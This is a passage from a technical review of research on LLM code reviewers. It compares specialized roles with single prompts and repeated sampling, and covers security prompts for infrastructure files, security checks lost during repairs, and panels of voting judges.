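I(A₁, A₂; B) = I(A₁; B) + I(A₂; B | A₁)

The last term is the information that the second report adds to the first. It cannot be negative, so two reports together contain at least as much information as one. But a verdict can get worse if the system combines the reports badly. Together, the four reviewers flagged one fewer faulty program than the correctness reviewer alone, perhaps because good scores from the other three raised the weighted total.

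On a larger set of 99 programs, the full system flagged 54 of 71 faulty ones (76.1%) and 14 of 28 correct ones (50%), for a Youden's J of 0.26. It was 68.7% accurate, while flagging every program would have been 71.7% accurate. Rajan attributes 43% of the false alarms to missing error handling, which some companies would want a reviewer to report even if the program works.

### Security prompts for configuration files

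Language models respond to security instructions, but the details of the prompt matter. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers of infrastructure configuration files. These files tell a tool which servers, storage and permissions to set up, so one bad setting can expose a whole system.

The general prompt was one sentence that asked the model, as a security expert, to analyze the code from a security perspective. The guided prompt gave the model the same role and told it to identify the configuration tool, list the typical security flaws for that tool, and then check the file, including its comments, for those flaws. The answer had to be a short table.

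On 169 flawed snippets from the programming forum Stack Overflow, the guided prompt raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 80% to 88% and Gemini's from 71% to 78%. The researchers also tested the models on 430 complete files from GitHub, 341 of which contained a flaw. With the general prompt, GPT-4o found only 42% of the flaws in these files and Gemini found 51%. The guided prompt raised GPT-4o's F1 score from 58% to 89% and Gemini's from 66% to 74%.

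Most of GPT-4o's improvement came from two of the eight types of flaw. The published rates imply that it found about 160 more flaws with the guided prompt, including 80 passwords or other secrets written into the file and 65 suspicious comments, such as a note that something still needs fixing. The guided prompt told the model to check comments, which the general prompt did not mention.

Other types improved less or got worse. These counts also follow from the published rates:

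| Flaw | Files | GPT-4o, general | GPT-4o, guided | Gemini, general | Gemini, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious comments | 75 | 7 | 72 | 11 | 48 |
| Unencrypted connections | 44 | 36 | 41 | 30 | 11 |
| No integrity check on downloads | 19 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Administrator rights by default | 9 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 4 |

Gemini missed 19 more unencrypted connections with the guided prompt than with the general one. It may have done so because it first had to write its own list of flaws, which made anything not on the list easier to overlook in the file. The demand for a short answer may also have contributed. Firouzi and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

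Both prompts told the model to review for security, so the experiment cannot show whether a security reviewer finds more flaws than a general one. The results do show that telling the model to look for security flaws was not enough when it reviewed complete files, and that giving it a procedure can help it find some flaws but make it miss others.

### Repairs that undo security settings

A security review can also become outdated as soon as someone repairs the code. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) measured how often this happens in configuration files for Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud services. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote files for 458 tasks under various prompts and temperature settings. One program checked whether each version was valid, and another, Checkov, checked it against fixed security rules. The model received the errors and tried again,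 up to five times.

In 823 of 5,968 such sequences (13.8%), a security check that passed in one version failed in the next. On a stricter count, this happened in 194 sequences (3.3%).

The two counts differ because one rule can apply to several parts of a file. Suppose a rule requires encryption for both of a file's storage areas. The broad count records a loss whenever the rule passes for at least one area before the repair and fails for at least one afterwards, so a file with one encrypted area and one unencrypted area counts as a loss even if the repair changes neither. The strict count records a loss only if the rule passes for both areas before the repair and fails for both afterwards, so it misses a repair that removes encryption from just one. The true rate probably lies between the two figures.

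Both percentages may also understate the risk of an individual repair, because they include sequences that had no repairs and so could not lose a check. Of the 4,440 repairs with security results from before and after the repair, 24.8% lost a check on the broad count and 5.2% on the strict count.

On the broad count, 28.1% of repairs that made an invalid file valid lost a security check, compared with 23.3% of repairs to files that were already valid. On the strict count, the difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

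Large rewrites were the main sign that a repair might lose a check. Repairs that lost a check changed 140 lines on average, while the others changed 54. An automatic classifier attributed 79% of the losses to restructuring, in which the model added, removed or replaced whole sections of the file. Nobody reviewed the classifier's decisions by hand. About 37% of the lost checks passed again later, usually after the next repair.

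Overall, the repairs still improved security. The average share of passed checks rose from 73.2% in the first version to 83.4% after four repairs, then fell to 82.6% after the fifth. These averages cover different sets of files, because repairs stopped once a file passed every check. Agyekum and Santos ran each configuration only once, and for most repair sequences their records do not show which of the two models wrote the file.

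The same thing could happen to the document program. Suppose a security reviewer gets the letters moved to private storage, and a reliability reviewer then asks for the program to retry failed uploads. A model that rewrites the whole upload step to add the retries may bring back `public=True`, so the security reviewer would need to review the program again after this repair. Agyekum and Santos also suggest telling the model which checks the current version already passes, but have not tested this.

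### Reliability and cost

The measurements are much less informative about reliability and cost. Rajan's system caught all seven programs with resource-management faults and six of the ten with performance problems. It used all four sets of rules together, so these results do not show what a reliability or performance reviewer would find alone. The published counts by type of fault also add up to only 58 of the 71 faulty programs.

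Reviewing for performance is a poor substitute for reviewing for cost. Suppose the firm's inbox contains 1,000 pages, of which 20 are new, and the recognition service charges one cent per page. If the program sends every page to the service each night, it costs $10 a night, when sending only the new pages would cost 20 cents. The program could still run quickly, so a reviewer who looks only for slow code would have nothing to report. To find the error, a reviewer has to know that the recognition step costs money and that most of the files were there the night before.

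Neither Rajan nor Firouzi and colleagues measured cloud spending or tested whether programs recover from failures. Researchers could test both without having a person judge the review. For reliability, they could make every third upload fail and count the letters missing from the results before and after the reviewer's repair. For cost, they could run both versions on the same files for a week and compare the number of paid pages. They would also have to check that the cheaper version still processes letters that change, and they would still need a list of planted errors to measure false alarms.

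### DeputyDev's six reviewers

Companies already use role-specific reviewers. *DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the healthcare company TATA 1mg built with separate reviewers for security, performance, maintainability, errors, documentation and logging, and agreement with the business requirements. All of them use Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The reviewers also receive different information. The security reviewer sees only the change with its title and description, while the performance and error reviewers also get related code from the rest of the project. The business reviewer also gets the task description and planning documents. In one example, it found that a program required at least four products for a display when the task description specified two. If the document program's task description mentioned local times, this reviewer would have enough information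 to find the time-zone error.

Dividing the information between reviewers also has a drawback. The security reviewer could spot `public=True` in the changed lines. But if the change only called an existing upload function that made files public, the reviewer would not see that function's code.

Each reviewer then revises its own first answer, which is a form of self-review. A final step merges comments about the same line and removes any that the model gave a low confidence score. Khare and colleagues do not report how many correct or false findings either step removes.

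Their evaluation measured time instead. For 30 days in 2024, DeputyDev reviewed about a third of the company's pull requests, and the rest formed two control groups. These are the results after the researchers excluded unusually large and small changes:

| Group | Pull requests | Average review time | Median review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With DeputyDev | 239 | 198 hours | 25 minutes |
| First control group | 244 | 240 hours | 46 minutes |
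| Second control group | 238 | 278 hours | 47 minutes |

The averages are weak evidence, because the two control groups differ by 39 hours, almost as much as the first control group differs from the DeputyDev group. The medians are more convincing, because they are nearly the same for the two control groups and about half as long for the DeputyDev group. But shorter reviews are not necessarily better, because developers may look less closely at code that a model has already approved.

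The experiment also used an earlier version of DeputyDev, in which a single GPT-4o prompt covered every concern. The six separate roles, which Khare and colleagues introduced because they expected better reviews, therefore cannot have caused the time savings.

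## Assigned perspectives against a single prompt and against repeated samples

DeputyDev's developers published no comparison of separate roles with a single prompt covering every concern. Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026) made this comparison in two pairs of systems in *When Single Agent Is Enough*. In the first pair, the single prompt produced better comments than 18 specialized reviewers and used about 3% as many tokens. In the second pair, where the reviewers could use software tools, the split system's comments were more often fully accurate, but fewer of them asked for a change.

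Li and colleagues had the comments rated but did not count the errors found, so neither result shows which arrangement finds more errors. The money for several specialized reviewers could instead pay for running one general reviewer several times. We found no study of code review that compares the two at equal cost. The available evidence is indirect and comes from programming exercises, a mathematics contest and product data.

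### Eighteen reviewers or one list

Hydra Reviewer, which Ren and colleagues published in 2025, divides a review into 18 dimensions, such as security, fault tolerance, performance, formatting and variable names. A separate reviewer for each dimension writes a comment, checks that the comment stays within that dimension, and removes irrelevant material. A final model call filters and combines the 18 comments. If each reviewer runs its three steps once, reviewing a single change takes 55 model calls.

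The competing system puts the instructions for all 18 dimensions into one prompt, so both systems get the same list of concerns. The comparison therefore tests only whether dividing the list among reviewers helps, not whether naming the concerns works better than a general request to find errors.

Li and colleagues ran both systems on 328 changes to Java programs, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, at temperature zero. They used separate model prompts to judge the comments. A comment that correctly identified problems counted as fully accurate if it contained nothing wrong or irrelevant, and as partly accurate otherwise. A comment counted as valid if it explicitly asked for a change meant to improve the code.

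| Measure | 18 reviewers | One prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness (1 to 10) | 6.28 | 7.42 |
| Clarity (1 to 10) | 7.97 | 8.68 |
| Relevance (1 to 10) | 8.27 | 8.72 |
| Fully accurate | 48.6% | 55.8% |
| Partly accurate | 21.0% | 15.4% |
| Valid | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Tokens per change | 47,222 | 1,610 |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant. Li and colleagues did not test the others. If we treat the two sets of comments as independent samples, the gap in full accuracy would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and the gap in validity about 1% of the time. Both systems reviewed the same changes, so comparing them change by change could give a clearer answer.

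The accuracy gap nearly disappears when partly accurate comments are included, at 69.6% for the 18 reviewers and 71.2% for the single prompt. The 18 reviewers differed mainly in mixing correct and incorrect points more often, which is more likely in a longer comment. Suppose one review of the document program reports the public storage, the skipped letters, the repeated charges and a problem that doesn't exist, while another reports only the public storage. The first review is only partly accurate and the second is fully accurate, even though the first found two more errors.

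Validity also can't replace a count of errors. A comment can count as valid even if it asks for a harmful change, and a comment that correctly finds nothing wrong doesn't count as valid.

### Problems left after the repair

Li and colleagues measured security, fault tolerance and performance separately, but only in the repaired code. In one test, ChatGPT rewrote each change to follow the system's comment. In another, the two systems repaired the code themselves, following a comment by a human reviewer. Eighteen model judges, one per dimension, then counted the problems in the result. These are the average numbers of problems per change:

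| Concern | Comment behind the repair | 18 reviewers | One prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | The system's own | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Security | A person's | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Fault tolerance | The system's own | 2.15 | 2.22 |
| Fault tolerance | A person's | 2.54 | 2.31 |
| Performance | The system's own | 1.68 | 1.29 |
| Performance | A person's | 1.35 | 1.08 |

Fault tolerance, which here means coping with unexpected input, is the closest the study comes to reliability. Performance, which includes the use of time, memory and other resources, is the closest it comes to cost. Only performance differed clearly in both tests, and the single prompt did better. The differences in security were not significant. The one significant difference in fault tolerance would not remain significant after correction for 18 comparisons.

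The relative gap was largest for problems with whether the code does what it should, which would include the time-zone error. After repairs based on the systems' own comments, the judges counted 1.64 such problems per change for the 18 reviewers and 0.94 for the single prompt. With human comments, the figures were 0.76 and 0.82, and the difference was not significant.

The paper states that the single prompt left significantly fewer problems in 14 of the 18 dimensions when it followed human comments, but its tables show this for only 12. In the other two of those 14, syntax and project conventions, the 18 reviewers left significantly fewer problems.

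These counts also depend on the repair. A longer comment may lead to more rewriting, which gives the judges more new code to criticize. Li and colleagues don't report how many problems the judges saw in the original changes, so we can't tell whether any of the reviews reduced that number. The judges' counts also correlated only moderately with those of two experienced Java developers (0.56 for security, 0.58 for fault tolerance and 0.47 for performance, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

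### Split reviewers that use tools

In the second pair of systems, the model alternated between reasoning and calling software tools, none of which was a security tool. Some tools fetched background, such as the surrounding code or the report of the problem the change was meant to solve. Others predicted defects, proposed repairs, detected poor structure, checked formatting or suggested log messages.

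One version gave all the tools to a single reviewer. The other had six reviewers, one to explain the change and five with their own specialties. Each could pass the work to another reviewer or write the final comment.

| Measure | Six reviewers | One reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate | 74.9% | 63.6% |
| Partly accurate | 11.0% | 25.7% |
| Valid | 79.6% | 97.8% |
| Tool calls per change | 3.95 | 2.35 |
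| Tokens per change | 35,031 | 3,667 |

The single reviewer was less accurate by 11.3 percentage points, a larger gap than the single prompt's 7.2-point lead in the first pair. By the same rough calculation as before, a gap this large would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the single reviewer as only slightly less accurate, and conclude that split systems do not produce more accurate comments.

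The extra accuracy may come from the additional tool calls. If so, requiring a single reviewer to call more tools might match that accuracy at a lower cost. The split version's low validity may be due to which reviewer writes the final comment. A reviewer whose job is to explain a change, or to decide whether it contains a defect, has less reason to ask for a specific improvement. Li and colleagues tested neither explanation. The repaired code did not differ significantly between the two versions in security, fault tolerance or performance.

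All these results come from one small model and one programming language. Newer models may handle a long list of concerns better, which would favor the single prompt, or they may make better use of specialized roles.

### What the same budget could buy

A developer could run the single prompt about 29 times for the price of one Hydra Reviewer run (47,222 / 1,610). At temperature zero those reviews would be nearly identical, so the developer would have to raise the temperature before merging them. Li and colleagues did not test this, but it is a serious alternative, since merging ten reviews by one model more than doubled recall in Zeng and colleagues' experiment with Multi-Review.

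A simple calculation shows when perspectives should do better. Suppose a general reviewer has a chance q of reporting a certain error in one run, and k runs are pooled. With k assigned perspectives instead, only one reviewer looks for this error, and finds it with a chance s. The perspectives have the better chance of finding the error if

s > 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

The following example applies this to the document program, with three reviews in each arrangement. The chances in the second and fourth columns are assumptions:

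| Error | General reviewer, one run | General reviewer, three runs | Security, reliability and cost reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public storage | 50% | 88% | 90% |
| Skipped letters | 30% | 66% | 70% |
| Repeated charges | 5% | 14% | 60% |
| Wrong time zone | 10% | 27% | 0% |
| Average number found | 0.95 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

Assigning perspectives barely helps with finding the public storage or the skipped letters, because three general reviews usually find those errors too. It helps with finding the repeated charges, which the general reviewer almost never reports. If the cost reviewer found that error only 30% of the time, the two arrangements would perform about equally well.

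A larger budget makes repeated sampling harder for assigned perspectives to beat. A general reviewer that reports an error in 10% of runs would have a 95% chance of reporting it at least once in 29 runs. But the extra runs would also produce more false alarms.

A fair experiment would give both arrangements the same model, number of tokens and merging step, then count the distinct errors found and the false alarms. Some of the errors would need to lie outside all the assigned perspectives, because missing such errors is the main weakness of dividing the work.

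### Varied prompts when one right answer is enough

Research on code generation is a partial substitute, because it has compared varied prompts with identical ones at the same number of attempts. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 programs for each of about 400 short Python exercises. An exercise counted as solved if at least one program passed the hidden tests.

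| Addition to the prompt | Exercises solved |
|---|---|
| None | 82.1% |
| A passage of nonsense verse | 81.6% |
| A role, such as mentor or innovator | 82.6% |
| An instruction on how to approach the problem | 89.9% |

Assigning roles led to about two more solved exercises than the unchanged prompt, and varying the instructions led to about 31 more. Varying the instructions also made the programs less similar to one another, while assigning roles hardly changed their similarity. This fits the experiment with infrastructure files, where GPT-4o had the role of a security expert in both prompts but found far more flaws when it also received a procedure. However, the role of a mentor doesn't specify any errors to look for, so a role that names a concern may help more.

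The additions must be relevant too. Wang and colleagues also tested ideas ranging from baking suggestions to a word-for-word repetition of the question. Ideas for solving the problem worked best. Baking suggestions and repetition did not help and sometimes did harm.

Their theory explains this with two conditions. The prompts must make the model succeed on different problems, and each prompt must be about as good overall as the original. Suppose N different prompts fail on a given problem with chances f₁ to f_N. Then

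f₁ × f₂ × … × f_N ≤ average of f₁ᴺ, f₂ᴺ, …, f_Nᴺ

The left side is the chance that all attempts fail when each prompt gets one attempt. The right side is the chance that all N attempts fail when they use the same prompt, averaged over the prompts. If one prompt fails 90% of the time and another fails 30% of the time, one attempt with each has a 27% chance of failing both times, compared with an average of 45% for two attempts with the same prompt.

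As with mixed pairs of models, this guarantees a result at least as good as the average prompt's, but not necessarily as good as the best prompt's. The second condition is therefore essential, because bad prompts could lower the average so much that mixing them would be worse than repeating the original prompt.

Most of these experiments used a temperature of 0.6. On another set of exercises, the researchers tried temperatures from 0 to 1.4, and varied instructions still beat the best result with an unchanged prompt by 2.6%. So varying the prompt can improve results in a way that raising the temperature does not. The gains were larger for weaker models, so they may be smaller for current ones.

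The measure suits programming because hidden tests can identify the one working program. In a multiple-choice exam, a model could raise it just by spreading its guesses over more options. Pooled review findings are more like the exam, because a developer has to check each finding without an answer key.

### Varied prompts when the answers go to a vote

In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) tested varied prompts in a mathematics contest with 50 olympiad-level problems. OpenAI's openly available model gpt-oss-120b made up to eight attempts at each problem, at a temperature of 1. The final answer came from a vote that gave more weight to more confident attempts.

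The original prompt told the model to plan, work step by step and check its work. Three others each gave it a different strategy: try small cases first, work backwards from the constraints, or identify the type of problem and apply a standard technique.

| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved, of 50 |
|---|---|
| Original only | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| Five original, one of each other prompt | 40 |
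| Three original, five others | 40 |
| Two of each | 38 |
| Small cases only | 37 |
| Working backwards only | 39 |
| Type of problem only | 36 |

The scores don't support Nitarach's conclusion that more variety makes the result worse. The three mixtures, each run only once, averaged 39.3, the same as the original prompt, whose scores ranged from 34 to 42. None of the mixtures produced a large gain. The equal mixture scored 38, about what its four prompts averaged separately (37.8). Switching to the smaller gpt-oss-20b made a much bigger difference, lowering the average score to 31.

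Nitarach's explanation is that the high temperature had already made the attempts independent, so varied prompts had no correlation left to remove. As evidence, the paper gives 19 estimates of the correlation between attempts, all of them negative. But the formula could not have produced anything else. For a problem with v right answers in N attempts, it calculates

estimate = [v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − (v/N)²] / [(v/N)(1 − v/N)] = −1 / (N − 1)

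The number of right answers cancels out, so with eight attempts the estimate is always −0.143, whether the model solved the problem once or seven times. As with repeated reviews, the correlation comes from differences in difficulty between problems, and a calculation on one problem at a time leaves out those differences. The paper also had to exclude the problems on which the attempts agreed completely, whether all right or all wrong, because the formula is undefined for them.

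A better explanation for the different results of the two studies is that Wang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, while Nitarach took a vote. Suppose prompt A solves an easy problem in 60% of attempts and never solves a hard one. Prompt B solves each of them in 20% of attempts. If all wrong attempts at a problem give the same wrong answer and a coin decides ties, eight attempts have these chances of success:

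| Problem and method | Prompt A eight times | Each prompt four times |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, at least one right | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Hard, at least one right | 0% | 59% |
| Easy, majority vote | 71% | 27% |
| Hard, majority vote | 0% | under 0.1% |

Prompt B is a good addition if one right answer is enough, because it adds a chance of solving the hard problem and leaves the chance of solving the easy one almost unchanged. In a vote, it reduces the right answer's share of the votes on the easy problem and is right too rarely to win on the hard one. Wang and colleagues also tested voting on mathematics problems and found that varied prompts did not consistently improve the results.

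The vote left many right answers unused in the contest too. According to the organizers' analysis, 20 attempts by gpt-oss-120b included at least one right answer for about 45.5 of the 50 problems, and 100 attempts for about 49. The larger number of attempts explains some of the gap to 39.3. Nitarach suggests replacing the vote with a program or model that checks the candidate answers, but did not test one.

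For code review, this is another reason to pool the findings of assigned perspectives and check each one, instead of taking a vote.

### Three prompts or three models

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models from different companies, each with three prompts, as a panel of 21 judges to check 12,726 product descriptions. This allows a comparison between varying the prompt and varying the model. The judges classified each description as supporting a stated property, such as the color silver, contradicting it, or leaving it open.

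Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between two judges that used the same model with different prompts, and 0.34 between two that used different models. The average over all pairs was 0.36, which gives the 21 judges an effective sample size of about 2.6 independent votes. By the same formula, three prompts for one model are equivalent to 1.5 independent votes, and three different models to 1.8.

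The accuracy of majority votes follows the same order. These are averages over the possible panels of each kind:

| Panel | Judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 1 | 88.0% |
| One model, three prompts | 3 | 89.9% |
| Three models, one prompt | 3 | 91.8% |
| Seven models, one prompt | 7 | 93.2% |
| Seven models, three prompts | 21 | 95.2% |

With three judges, varying the model was 1.9 percentage points more accurate than varying the prompt. Part of that advantage comes from outvoting weak models, since single judges ranged from 76% to 92% accuracy. The best model with three prompts reached 92.9%, and the best three-model panel reached 93.4%. Someone who already knows which model is best would gain little from adding two others.

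The figures for the larger panels may be too high. Scarinci and colleagues accepted the original label for 89% of the products without human review because the full panel agreed with it. Errors that the panel shared with the original labels therefore count as correct answers. An expert reviewed a sample of 400 of these labels and overturned 3%.

The three prompts asked the same question but also differed in wording, which has little to do with assigned perspectives. One was a direct instruction, one added worked examples, and one gave the model a role and detailed guidelines. At a temperature as low as 0.1, repeating one prompt would probably have produced nearly identical answers, so the different wording may have made the errors considerably less alike than repeated runs would have. A higher temperature might have had a similar effect, but Scarinci and colleagues did not include repeated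 runs of the same prompt.
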